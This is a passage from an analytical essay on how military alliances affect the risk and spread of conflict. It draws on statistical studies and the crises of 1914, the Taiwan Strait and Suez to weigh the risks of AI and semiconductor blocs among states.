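The period in which an alliance forms may be especially dangerous. Benson and Smith (2021) point out that few events shift power as much as creating or enlarging an alliance, and that the target can often see the shift coming and may fight to prevent it. In an AI agreement, a long gap between announcement and effect would create the same incentive. If members declare that they will stop servicing the rival's chipmaking machines in twelve months, the rival has twelve months in which threats could still prevent the cutoff. It would probably pressure the most hesitant member rather than go to war.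 The Atlantic Council's *Entangling Alliances* (2022) likewise predicts that adversaries will test the limits of new or strengthened alliances.

As both camps grow, fewer states have ties to both. Wayman argues in *Bipolarity and War* that war becomes more likely when alliances cluster into two camps, but that the wars that do occur are smaller when power is concentrated in two states. A plausible reason for the first effect is that clustering removes go-betweens such as Kazakhstan, which have something to lose from a breach between the camps. Such states also leave each camp unsure of their support, which may make both camps more careful. In AI agreements, the clause to look for is one that requires exclusivity, either by banning dual membership, as the draft American letter does, or by allowing members to test and buy only one another's systems.

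### Deterrence

The main argument for alliances is that a rival that expects to face several opponents will leave each of them alone. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, explain that this is difficult to achieve because a state's threat to defend another state is less believable than its threat to defend its own territory. This is why some Europeans doubted during the Cold War that the United States would risk an attack on New York to defend Paris.

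Economic retaliation has the same problem, since the leader's own companies would lose sales to defend the partner. Suppose the rival gains 5 units by coercing the partner, but would lose 2 if the partner retaliated alone and 12 if the whole bloc did. If the rival puts the chance of joint retaliation at 20%, it expects to lose 4 units to retaliation, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead. At 50% it expects to lose 7 and holds back. Coercion stops being worthwhile once the chance passes 30%, so in this case a promise can deter the rival even if the bloc probably won't keep it.

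Joint retaliation against coercion is the AI provision closest to a defence pact. To deter coercion, it would need a deadline and the definition, procedure and duties that the San Francisco Declaration lacks. It would also have to share the losses from retaliating among members, or those with the most to lose would probably find a reason to delay.

Benson also borrows a distinction from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats. Allies make a deterrent promise to keep a rival from starting something, and a compellent one to make it change what it is already doing. Britain and France made a compellent promise in 1832, when they agreed to use force if the Netherlands did not withdraw its troops from Belgian territory. An AI bloc could promise to retaliate against any future ban on gallium, or it could order the rival to lift an existing ban by March. The rival could comply with the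 first by doing nothing, but would have to back down publicly to comply with the second.

### Restraint

Allies can also restrain each other. *To Concede or to Resist* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds, 2014) models a crisis among a challenger, its target and the target's ally. The alliance affects both what the challenger is willing to demand and how the target responds. If the target values the alliance highly, its ally's advice to settle can persuade it to concede before the dispute escalates. Glenn Snyder explains that a state restrains an ally by threatening to withhold force, whereas it deters an enemy by threatening to use it.

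Suppose the rival demands that the partner repeal a law barring the rival's AI models from the partner's hospitals. The leader considers the law unimportant and hints that it won't join any retaliation over it. The partner needs the leader's chips more than it needs the law, so it repeals the law.

Restraint of this kind involves a sacrifice, usually by the weaker state. Snyder also warns that an opponent may take conciliation for weakness and press harder next time, so settling one dispute may lead to another. Restraint also depends on the leader wanting peace, because a leader that would welcome a confrontation can instead use its control over chip supplies to push its partner toward one.

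An AI agreement would support restraint if members had to consult before retaliating and could expect help only if they had done so. It would also have to give members something they are afraid to lose, because a declaration that offers only a seat at a summit gives the bloc's leader little leverage.

### Wording that limits the duty to help

Governments can try to prevent entrapment when they draft a treaty. Tongfi Kim's 2011 article *Why alliances entangle but seldom entrap states* is a leading statement of the view that entrapment is rare. In Onea's summary of this view, strong states write narrow conditions for intervention. If a partner then provokes a war outside those conditions, its ally can stay out without breaking the treaty.

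Treaties vary a great deal in how firmly they commit members to fight. Benson contrasts the 1939 Pact of Steel, in which Germany and Italy promised each other unlimited support in any war, with the Triple Alliance of 1882, which covered unprovoked attacks and so let each member judge whether an attack had been provoked. He reads the "constitutional processes" clause in many American treaties as a promise that the United States might intervene. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, find that alliances among democracies are more likely to include a duty to consult instead of an advance commitment to fight. They suggest that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking promises and therefore make promises they expect to keep.

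An AI agreement could borrow these devices. It might limit joint retaliation to cases of unprovoked coercion against a member, let each member's parliament decide whether to retaliate, or exclude disputes that began before the member joined. It would also have to define where it applies. The Lieber Institute notes that the geographic scope of Indo-Pacific defence treaties is still unclear, and an AI agreement would raise similar questions about a member's data centre on foreign soil.

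Onea objects that escape clauses protect only states that have a formal treaty. In an informal partnership, no text limits the support, which can grow gradually until the leader is defending interests it would never have agreed to defend at the outset. Snyder, by contrast, thinks that a weak and ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Both may be right, because doubt about whether help will come makes a partner cautious, while doubt about the limits of that help gives it room to ask for more. Non-binding AI declarations leave open both whether help will come and how far it will go.

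### Firm promises and vague ones

According to Snyder, a weak, ambiguous promise gives a state more influence over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more influence over an adversary. Zagare and Kilgour model this trade-off as a game. The rival first decides whether to make a demand, which the partner concedes or refuses. If the partner refuses, the leader backs it or abandons it. If the leader backs it, the rival fights or gives way. If the leader abandons it, the partner submits and either stays in the alliance or leaves. The table gives their hypothetical payoffs for a rival that would rather fight than give way. Higher numbers are better.

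| Outcome | Rival | Partner | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Partner concedes at once | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Leader backs partner, rival gives way | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Leader backs partner, rival fights | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Leader abandons partner, partner stays | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader abandons partner, partner leaves | 8 | 1 or −1 | 0 |

Suppose the leader's promise is vague and everyone puts the chance that it will back its partner at 30%. The partner expects at most 1.9 from refusing (30% of 4 plus 70% of 1) and gets 2 from conceding, so it concedes. The rival foresees this and makes its demand. Now suppose the promise is certain. The partner refuses, because 4 is better than 2. The rival can expect only 1 from a fight, so it prefers to leave things as they are.

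So the firm promise leads to peace instead of a concession, as long as the rival believes it. A rival that still thinks the chance is 30% will make the demand, meet a refusal and end up in a conflict. For the leader, the vague promise yields 4, while the firm one yields 10 if the rival reads it correctly and 1 if not. The firm promise is better unless the rival misreads it more than two-thirds of the time. The threshold is this high because conflict is only slightly worse for this leader than abandoning its partner, which may be realistic for a round of tariffs. If conflict scored −50, as a war might, the threshold would fall to one-tenth, and the leader would also have good reason to break its word.

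The leader may not want to keep even the original promise. Against a rival that is sure to fight, backing the partner gives the leader a payoff of 1, while abandoning it gives 2 if the partner stays and 0 if it leaves. The leader prefers to back the partner only if the chance that it would otherwise leave is above 50%. Zagare and Kilgour conclude that an unequivocal promise works only when the partner's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise the leader does best to "straddle", supporting the partner with some probability but not certainty. This sometimes deters the rival and restrains the partner, but it never deters a rival that would rather fight than back down. They cite American policy on Taiwan, which is deliberately vague about when Washington would help, as an attempt to deter Beijing and restrain Taipei at the same time.

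A leader might try to avoid choosing between firmness and conciliation by warning the rival in public and cautioning the partner in private. Snyder points out that the private message can leak, which limits how far the two messages can differ. Snyder also notes that a mixed policy may turn out better or worse than consistent firmness or conciliation.

Precise wording could partly solve this problem. An AI agreement could promise certain retaliation if a rival cuts off a member that has imposed no new controls on it in the past year, and promise nothing otherwise. That would deter an unprovoked cut-off without protecting a member that provokes a dispute. But the rival would also learn exactly which members it can safely coerce. The members would also have to agree on what counts as a new control, which would be difficult because governments on both sides tend to describe their latest restriction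 as a response to the other's last one.

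## Do alliances make war more likely in the statistical record?

Whether alliances make war more likely depends mostly on what the allies promise. States that can count on an ally's support in any war, including one they start, begin far more disputes. Some studies find that states with a defence pact are attacked somewhat less often than similar states without one, while others find that they are attacked about as often. These results are hard to interpret because governments tend to look for allies when they already expect trouble.

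Most of this research uses the directed dyad-year as its unit, which is one state's behaviour towards another in one year. France and Germany in 1900 give two observations, whether France started a militarised dispute with Germany and whether Germany started one with France. Researchers compare how often disputes start when the states involved have allies and when they don't, adjusting for factors such as distance, relative strength and whether both states are democracies.

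### Promises to attack, to defend and to stay out

In a 2003 study of the years 1816 to 1944, the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds separated three promises that earlier researchers had often treated as one: to join an ally's attack, to defend an ally, and to stay neutral. She found that states promised offensive help or neutrality started more disputes, and that states with a defence pact faced fewer. A government planning an attack has good reason to secure promises of neutrality first, as Germany did with the Soviet Union in August 1939.

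The finding on offensive alliances rests on very few treaties. Benson shows that three agreements account for 39% of the pre-1945 observations with an offensive alliance, and for 60% of the disputes started by states with such alliances. When he removed the 215 most influential of 69,730 observations, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The finding on defence pacts passed the same test but disappeared when he extended the data to 2000. For the longer period, he estimates about 7% fewer disputes, with a margin of error that includes zero.

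Benson then re-sorted the treaties by whether they aim to change or keep the status quo and by what triggers the duty to help. His comparison covers 1816 to 2000 and 172,196 directed dyad-years. The first two promises in the table belong to the state that might start a dispute, and the other three to its potential target.

| Promise | Number of promises | Yearly chance of a dispute | Change from no alliance |
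|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | – | 0.63% | – |
| Support for coercing others, in any circumstances | 33 | 2.2% | +249% |
| Support for coercing others, only if they reject a stated demand | 19 | No clear difference | – |
| Defence, with first strikes allowed | 64 | About 0.79% | +25% |
| Defence, only after an attack | 139 | 0.52% | −18% |
| Defence, with room to opt out | 64 | No clear difference | – |

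The first promise more than triples the chance of a dispute, but it makes up only about a tenth of the total. The 18% reduction comes from the most common promise and amounts to about one fewer dispute per thousand directed dyad-years. That estimate is also imprecise. Benson's standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 3% to 29%, and the result weakens if he leaves out his measures of shared borders and similar foreign policies. We can learn almost nothing from his second row, because those 19 promises provide only 35 observations and one dispute.

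Defence pacts look better when a major power has promised to defend a minor power if it is attacked. Benson estimates that the minor power's yearly chance of a violent dispute then falls from 0.51% to 0.31%, a drop of 39%. He found no other case in which an alliance deterred violence. When both allies are major powers and the treaty lets them strike first, the chance of a violent attack on either ally rises by 174%, perhaps because the adversary decides to strike before the allies do. The rise may also reflect governments signing such treaties mainly when they think war is close.

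### The argument over defence pacts

In 2011 Jesse Johnson and Leeds published *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?*, which covered the world from 1816 to 2001. According to a Rice University press release, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011), they found that states with defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. The second finding counts against emboldenment, which should lead members to start more disputes.

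Johnson and Leeds's result depends on which treaties they counted. As Williams explains in *Alliances and War*, an online course text, they dropped secret pacts, which can't deter anyone, and pacts that would not apply against the particular challenger. Where a treaty obliged only one side to help, they counted it only for the side that could expect help. Williams ran his own test for 1816 to 2014 without these refinements, counting a state as allied if it had any defence treaty with a third country. He found no significant effect on attacks by or against members, and he suspects this is because his measure was too blunt.

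That may be right, but Benson also found no overall effect of defence pacts through 2000, using more detailed treaty records. His study and Johnson and Leeds's cover nearly the same years, so the difference in their findings must come from choices about which treaties, pairs of states and control variables to include. An effect that depends on such choices is probably not very large.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, compared the amount of conflict before and after states formed alliances. Each observation covers ten years and records whether an alliance formed in the fifth year. Each state serves as its own comparison, which removes many differences between states that ally and states that don't. They concluded that alliances do not deter. The Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* took this as a reason for governments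 to judge alliances by their other benefits, such as geostrategic ones.

In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson (2017) reported that their finding survived many of these changes in design. They argued that the change that reversed it suits a test of the "steps to war" theory, in which rivals approach war through a series of hostile moves, including forming alliances, but not a test of deterrence. They also accepted that parts of both theories could be true.

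Timing is one way this could happen. A new alliance might alarm a rival for a few years and then deter it for decades. Comparing the years just before and just after the signing would mostly capture the rival's initial alarm, while counting every year of the treaty would mostly capture the later deterrence, especially for a long-lived alliance such as NATO. *The window before* (Benson and Smith, 2025) similarly draws attention to the long period when allies are still implementing an agreement and it does not yet deter rivals.

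Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to identify which cases could be used to distinguish provocation from deterrence. He argued that both sides of the debate had included cases they should have left out. When he re-analysed their data, he found suggestive evidence that alliances provoke only when the two states have no recent history of conflict or alliance, and deter when they have one. A possible reason is that an established enemy learns little new about its opponent's intentions from an alliance, whereas a state with no quarrel may see it as a sign of hostility.

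If Morrow's pattern carried over to AI, the most provocative step for a bloc would be to bring in states that had no earlier quarrel with the rival. For Pax Silica, that would mean countries like Qatar more than countries like Japan. Applying the pattern to AI is highly speculative, though, because Morrow's result is about defence pacts and he calls it only suggestive.

### Later studies

Recent researchers have mostly asked which alliances deter. Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu found that deterrence depends on both the military strength and the foreign-policy positions of allies, according to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). *Do birds of a feather deter better?* (2025), which covers 1816 to 2011, reports that states are less often the targets of disputes or wars if their defensive allies are culturally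 similar to them. The proposed explanation is that similar states write rules they can keep, so outsiders take their promises more seriously. If so, a large and culturally varied alliance would deter less than its combined strength suggests.

An effect on disputes may not extend to wars. In *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, Choi (2024) tested extended dependence, a measure that combines trade and alliances on the theory that a state hesitates to attack a country whose allies it trades with. Earlier work had linked this measure to fewer disputes short of war. Choi found no effect on war itself, which suggests that such ties may restrain states in smaller quarrels but not when the stakes are highest. However, wars are much rarer than disputes, so a modest effect on them would be hard to detect.

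Choi revisited the subject in 2025 in *Do Alliances Deter War?*, but Williams still considers the question unsettled and expects more studies.

### States look for allies when they expect trouble

A simple comparison of states with and without allies can give the wrong answer even if the data are perfect. Suppose alliances always cut the chance of a dispute by a fifth, but most threatened states have an ally and most safe states don't. The numbers below are invented.

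| Group | Number of states | Chance of a dispute | Expected disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, with an ally | 80 | 8% | 6.4 |
| Threatened, no ally | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Safe, with an ally | 100 | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| Safe, no ally | 800 | 1% | 8.0 |

The 180 states with allies have 7.2 disputes, a rate of 4%. The 820 states without allies have 10, a rate of about 1.2%. Alliances appear to more than triple the risk, although in this example they reduce it for every state.

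If researchers could measure the threat to each state, they could isolate the effect of alliances on war by comparing only states under similar threat. Strength and distance are easy to measure, but as Campbell (2019) points out in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, a rival's intentions are not, and they may matter most. Past disputes are a poor substitute because they miss threats that have only just appeared. Comparing the same state before and after an alliance doesn't solve the problem either. Britain and Poland signed their alliance a week before Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, so a before-and-after comparison would record an alliance followed by war, even though Germany was already preparing to invade when they signed.

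The bias can also favor alliances. Campbell notes that an alliance will look like a successful deterrent if the supposed aggressor never meant to attack. Governments may also sign pacts mainly with reliable allies in situations where they expect deterrence to work, in which case the record would overstate how well alliances deter attacks in general.

Campbell tried to deal with the problem by jointly modelling whether a state has a defence pact that would apply against a given challenger and whether that challenger starts a dispute. He used Johnson and Leeds's data for 1816 to 2000. The method requires something that affects whether a state has allies but doesn't otherwise affect whether anyone attacks it. Campbell chose the infant mortality rate and its yearly change, on the theory that a government under pressure to improve public services will look for an ally so it can spend less on defence.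 He adjusted for income and recent civil war, because infant mortality could affect conflict through those. In the joint model, defence pacts neither deterred nor provoked disputes.

This is one of the more serious attempts to address the selection problem, but it's a working paper and its central assumption is open to doubt. High infant mortality could also be a sign of a weak government, which might tempt a neighbour to attack for reasons that income and civil war don't fully capture. Campbell also had to choose a mathematical form for the link between the unmeasured causes of alliances and those of disputes, and he picked the one that best predicted disputes among the 30% of state pairs he had held back. That is reasonable, but a form that predicts disputes well can still give a wrong estimate of how alliances affect them.

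The same problem would affect any early attempt to judge AI blocs by their results. Governments set up Pax Silica when the United States and China were already in conflict over chips and minerals, so more disputes after December 2025 would not by themselves show that the partnership caused any of them.

### Once a dispute has started

Leeds writes in an explainer for Good Authority, a political science site, that defence pacts make an attack less likely but make the United States more likely to enter a war if one occurs.

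How much a pact widens a war depends partly on whether allies keep their word. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found in 2000 that states kept about 75% of the alliance promises triggered by war between 1816 and 1944. In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of about 50%, with 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. If three allies decided independently, the chance that at least one would join a war would be 98% with each keeping its promise 75% of the time, and 53% with each keeping it 22% of the time.

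Neither rate measures how reliable the average promise is, because wars test only some promises. A rival is more likely to attack a state whose allies it expects to stay out. The firmest promises may therefore deter attacks and never be counted, which would make allies look less dependable than they are.

Alliance promises also seem to draw the United States into few conflicts. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley found only five cases since 1945 in which an alliance may have brought the country into a conflict it might otherwise have avoided: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considered even these doubtful, since Washington had its own reasons to act each time. Five is a small number for a country that has signed defence pacts with more than 60 others, according to a *War on the Rocks* article of the same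 title.

Beckley's count is good evidence about how a superpower behaves, since a superpower is strong enough to disappoint its partners. It is much weaker evidence about partners that follow a superpower into its conflicts. In an AI bloc, the risk of members following the leader may matter more, because most of them depend on it for chips.

Alliances can also keep a crisis from escalating. In *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, Hwang (2025) found that allies restrain each other's military responses, most strongly when one is much more powerful than the other. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found in 1984 that a minor power's alliance with a major power tended to stop conflicts from growing into wars, but Paul Senese and John Vasquez found in 2008 that major-power alliances made crises escalate. Benson thinks both findings can be right, because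 a promise to defend a weak state after an attack reduces conflict, while a pact that lets major powers strike first increases it.

Benson estimates that the type of defence pact that deters best cuts the number of disputes by 18%. Even with that cut, more disputes will draw in other states if the share of disputes that spread rises by more than 22%, for instance from 15% to 19%.

Zeev Maoz (2006) studied the whole system of states instead of pairs. For each year from 1816 to 2002, he measured how sharply ties such as alliances and trade divided states into separate camps, and he found more conflict in years when the division was sharper. Of the studies here, this one is closest to the question of rival blocs because it measures division itself rather than the effect of one treaty on one pair. But it has fewer than 200 yearly observations, and neighbouring years closely resemble each other,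 so the result depends mostly on a few long periods. The direction of cause is also unclear, since states that expect a major war have reason to form camps before it starts.

### Agreements that carry no duty to fight

None of the AI agreements contains a promise of unlimited support for an ally's aggression, the type associated with the largest increase in disputes. They also lack a duty to defend a member after an attack, the type that seems to deter. Benson's closest category is defence promises with room to opt out. Given the standard error, their effect could be anywhere from 21% fewer disputes to 18% more, so even its direction is uncertain. The 64 promises in this category also concern armed attack, not economic pressure.

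Defence cooperation agreements may be a better comparison. Two governments use these to organise joint research, arms sales and military exercises, and neither has to fight for the other. Williams, using data that Brandon Kinne published in 2020, reports that governments have signed more than 2,000 of them since 1980. According to IGCC, a University of California research institute, only 10% to 15% of today's alliances require any activity in peacetime, whereas cooperation agreements are for routine work. The working groups that the San Francisco signatories promised resemble these agreements more than a dormant defence pact.

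Kinne found that such agreements are good predictors of peace and arms trade between the two states that sign them. For AI, that would suggest fewer quarrels within each bloc, for instance between Japan and South Korea. The finding doesn't cover how signatories get on with outsiders, which is what matters for rivalry between blocs. The selection problem applies here too, because governments that sign a cooperation agreement are usually on good terms already.

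In a doctoral dissertation, *From deterrence to emboldening*, Lee (2025) found that strong peacetime military support from a powerful patron emboldens the states it protects to start disputes. Supplying chips and data centres might have a similar effect if the recipient took this as a sign that the patron would defend it. But Lee studied military support between allies, and a supply of chips may not convince anyone that the patron would send soldiers.

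The standard data sets would not record the AI agreements. Japan had a defence treaty with the United States before it joined Pax Silica and still has it, so a researcher following the usual rules would code Japan the same way before and after it joined. India would count as having no defensive ally in either period.

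## When have alliances widened a crisis, and when have they limited one?

In July 1914 Germany helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a European war by promising Austria-Hungary its support before Vienna had settled on a plan. In the crises over Taiwan, Suez and Cuba, the stronger ally held its partner back or settled without it. But commitments to weaker partners had also helped bring the superpowers close to war over Taiwan and Cuba.

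Statistical studies count promises and disputes but rarely show why a government acted. Letters, minutes and telegrams sometimes do. The test for each decision, which Onea applies to entrapment, is whether the government would have made it without the promise.

### July 1914

The great powers had promised each other less than the scale of the First World War might suggest. *Alliance System 1914* (Kronenbitter, 2019) describes the main agreements. Under the Dual Alliance of 1879, Germany had to help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked it. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, insisted that this applied only if Vienna had cleared its actions with Berlin and had not provoked the attack, because he didn't want Vienna deciding when Germany went to war. Italy joined the two in the Triple Alliance of 1882. France and Russia promised in 1894 to help each other against a German attack. Britain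 had settled colonial disputes with both but owed neither military help, and no treaty required Russia to defend Serbia.

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Several leaders in Vienna had wanted a war with Serbia for years and saw their opportunity. But Russia might protect Serbia, so they first asked what Germany would do.

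At a lunch on 5 July 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support, even if the result was war with Russia. The ambassador's telegram, *The “Blank Check”* (1914), also records the Kaiser's opinion that Russia was not at all ready for war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the promise and described it as "required by the obligations" of the alliance, as quoted in Mental Floss' *Germany Gives Austria-Hungary a “Blank Check”*. That was untrue. The treaty covered a Russian attack, not an Austrian war on Serbia, so he was making a new promise.

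The table lists the main decisions of the crisis and whether a promise to an ally obliged the government to take them.

| Date | Decision | Did an agreement with an ally require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary full support | No |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum | No |
| 26 July | Russia begins preparing to mobilise | No |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | No |
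| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation | Only on a literal reading of its agreement with France |
| 1 August | France mobilises | Yes, under its agreement with Russia |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia | No; Russia had not attacked Austria-Hungary |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | No |
| 3 August | Italy declares neutrality | No, but its treaty allowed it |
| 4 August | Britain declares war on Germany | No; Germany had invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839 |

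The Franco-Russian agreement came closest to an automatic mechanism. Its second article required both countries to mobilise all their forces at once if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilised. Taken literally, even an Austro-Hungarian mobilisation against Serbia would have obliged France to mobilise its whole army. France didn't read it that way. According to Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914* in 1914-1918-Online, France waited for reliable news of German moves and pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border so that Britain would not see it as the aggressor.

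Vienna's ministers designed the ultimatum for Serbia to refuse. They held it back until the French president had left Russia, so that France and Russia could not agree on a response in person. Serbia accepted nearly all the demands, and even the Kaiser thought the reason for war had gone. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, tried to restrain Vienna only at the last minute, when he saw that Britain would probably join a European war, but Vienna carried on.

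The best evidence that the German promise mattered comes from an earlier crisis. Kronenbitter explains that Germany restrained Austria-Hungary during its confrontation with Russia over the Balkans in the winter of 1912–13. Austria-Hungary and Russia did not go to war then, but they did in 1914, when Germany gave Vienna its support. The comparison is imperfect because the murder of Franz Ferdinand gave Vienna a grievance it had lacked before and removed an opponent of war with Serbia. The earlier restraint also left leaders in Vienna feeling that Germany had let them down, so in 1914 they made sure of its approval in advance and feared a repeat when Berlin began to waver.

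Italy stayed out of the war in 1914, despite its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their treaty, published by German History in Documents and Images as *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*, obliged members to help an ally that others attacked "without direct provocation". If a member felt threatened and started the war itself, the others owed it only benevolent neutrality. According to WWI Today, Italy argued that Austria-Hungary's war on Serbia wasn't defensive. The treaty gave Italy a lawful way to stay out, but Italy also had other reasons to do so. Austria-Hungary had hidden its plans from Italy, and many Italians hoped to annex Austria-Hungary's Italian-speaking regions. Italy joined the war on the other side in May 1915. A limit on joint retaliation in an AI agreement might similarly give a member that already wanted to refuse a respectable way to do so.

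Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, kept its promise vague because he feared that a definite pledge would make France or Russia readier to risk war. German leaders hoped Britain would stay neutral. When a mistaken report from their ambassador in London briefly led them to think it might, they tried to send their army only to the east. Some historians therefore argue that an earlier British commitment would have made Germany accept mediation. Mombauer thinks it unfair to blame Grey, who could not have made that commitment because most of the cabinet would not have gone to war over Serbia.

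### Alliance ties or German choices?

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory*, argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, expected it to be long and bloody, and never lost control of events. If he is right, Austria-Hungary did not entrap Germany, and Germany mostly used the alliance to pursue its own aims.

Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, describes Germany's promise of support as closer to a reckless bet. German leaders expected Vienna to strike quickly, thought Russia wasn't ready to fight, and doubted that the Tsar would defend a state accused of sheltering the killers of a royal heir. Bethmann Hollweg accepted the risk of a European war and preferred one in 1914 to one a few years later, but on 5 July he didn't think one was likely. When war became likely, he and the Kaiser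 tried to amend their promise. This counts against the strongest version of Lieber's argument, although a government that wanted war might also have called for restraint to make Russia look responsible.

Germany's promise to support Austria may have been rational despite its risks. In *After Sarajevo*, Zagare asks why Germany would give a weaker state control over part of its foreign policy. He models the decision as a game in which the players are uncertain about each other's preferences, and finds that the promise was consistent with what German and Austrian leaders believed at the time.

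Some of the disagreement about alliances is about which event needs explaining. Christensen and Snyder used 1914 as their main example of chain-ganging, in which states follow allies into war because losing them would endanger their own security. Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, objects that chain-ganging did not cause the war to break out. Christensen and Snyder reply in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they never claimed it did, and were explaining why European wars spread across the continent. Both claims can be true. Choices in Vienna and Berlin probably explain the start of the war better than any treaty does, while alliances help explain why it spread to France within days.

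Treaty obligations only partly explain how the war spread. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, but Austria-Hungary, the ally it was supposedly protecting, waited until 6 August. Germany attacked France because its generals assumed that France would fight for Russia and had planned to send most of their army west first. The Franco-Russian alliance therefore widened the war through German expectations, before France had done any fighting to honour it.

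Kronenbitter argues that doubts about allies' loyalty made leaders more willing to take risks before the First World War. He rejects the common view that two rigid blocs caused the war. From 1904 onwards, governments treated each crisis as a test of their alliances, which left less room for compromise. Germany and Austria-Hungary worried that Italy and Romania would defect, and concluded that time favoured their opponents. This matters for AI because the present blocs are loose, and loose promises are often assumed to be safer. If Washington treated a partner's position on a minor export dispute as a test of its loyalty, the dispute would become harder to settle.

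### The Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 and 1958

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government kept Taiwan and some small islands just off the mainland, including Quemoy and Matsu. When the first crisis began, the United States had a fleet in the area but no defence treaty with Chiang's government. The People's Republic had signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950. Each promised to help the other if Japan or a state allied with Japan attacked it, wording that covered the United States.

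On 3 September 1954, mainland artillery shelled Quemoy. Beijing probably did this partly to discourage Washington from signing a treaty with Chiang, but the two signed one three months later. The treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and left Quemoy and the other islands close to the mainland to later agreement. In an exchange of notes that month, Chiang's government also accepted that any use of force would require joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence. Chiang thus gained a promise of protection but gave up much of his freedom to start a war.

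The United States combined threats to Beijing with pressure on Chiang. When mainland troops captured one of the northern islands in January 1955, American officials persuaded him to abandon the neighbouring Dachen group, and the US Navy helped evacuate it. Congress authorised President Dwight Eisenhower to defend Taiwan and related positions. In March he spoke publicly about using nuclear weapons. On 23 April the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks, and the shelling soon died down. Just after Zhou's offer, Eisenhower's envoys asked Chiang to leave Quemoy and Matsu as well, but he refused.

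By 1958 Chiang had stationed about a third of his ground forces on the offshore islands. Losing those forces would have endangered Taiwan itself, so the United States had a reason to defend places that its treaty didn't name. This looks a lot like Onea's classic entrapment, in which a weaker ally exposes itself to defeat so that its protector has to act. But Chiang also valued the islands as a foothold for returning to the mainland, so entrapment may not have been his main purpose.

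Mainland guns began shelling Quemoy again on 23 August 1958, firing tens of thousands of shells on the first day. American warships escorted Chiang's supply convoys but stayed about three miles from the island. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said publicly that putting so many troops on the islands had been foolish. In October he got Chiang to join a statement that the Nationalists would not rely mainly on force to recover the mainland. By then, Beijing had announced a pause in the bombardment.

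The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited Beijing three weeks before the shelling, but Mao Zedong seems not to have told him about the plan. After the shelling began, Khrushchev sent his foreign minister to find out what Mao intended. On 7 September, the day after Zhou had again offered talks, Khrushchev warned Eisenhower that an attack on China would be an attack on the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders later complained that he had waited until the danger was over. In June 1959 Moscow cancelled its promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, probably partly because Mao's risk-taking had alarmed Soviet leaders.

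The American commitment explains Washington's behaviour better than the islands' military value does. Eisenhower feared that losing the islands would break morale on Taiwan and make other allies doubt him. It's less clear how well the commitment deterred Beijing. Mainland forces didn't try to land on Quemoy in either crisis, but Mao may not have wanted to take it, since capturing the islands would have removed Chiang's last foothold near the mainland and made Taiwan's separation look more permanent.

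### Suez, 1956

Britain and France were NATO allies of the United States, but the North Atlantic Treaty did not cover Egypt. In 1950 the three governments had declared that they would act against any violation of Middle Eastern frontiers or armistice lines. Egypt bought weapons from the Soviet bloc, but the Soviet Union had not promised to defend it. Egypt also had defence pacts with Syria and Saudi Arabia, but neither joined the fighting.

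The Suez crisis began on 26 July 1956, when President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalised the British- and French-owned company that ran the Suez Canal. Three months later, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed at Sèvres, near Paris, that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then intervene as if to separate the two sides. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, had been unwilling to attack without help against the Egyptian air force. The agreement widened the crisis by giving Israel the support it wanted and giving Britain and France a pretext to intervene.

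Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October 1956, British and French aircraft began bombing two days later, and British and French paratroops landed on 5 November. None of the three countries had told Eisenhower. He took a ceasefire resolution to the United Nations and put financial pressure on Britain. Holders were selling sterling, and Britain lost about $279 million of its reserves in November. Washington refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund, or to organise emergency oil supplies for Western Europe, until Britain agreed to leave. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November. France had arranged its own IMF credit beforehand, so it would have found it easier to continue, but it could hardly do so alone. The last British and French troops left in December, and Israel withdrew from Sinai the following March, also under American pressure.

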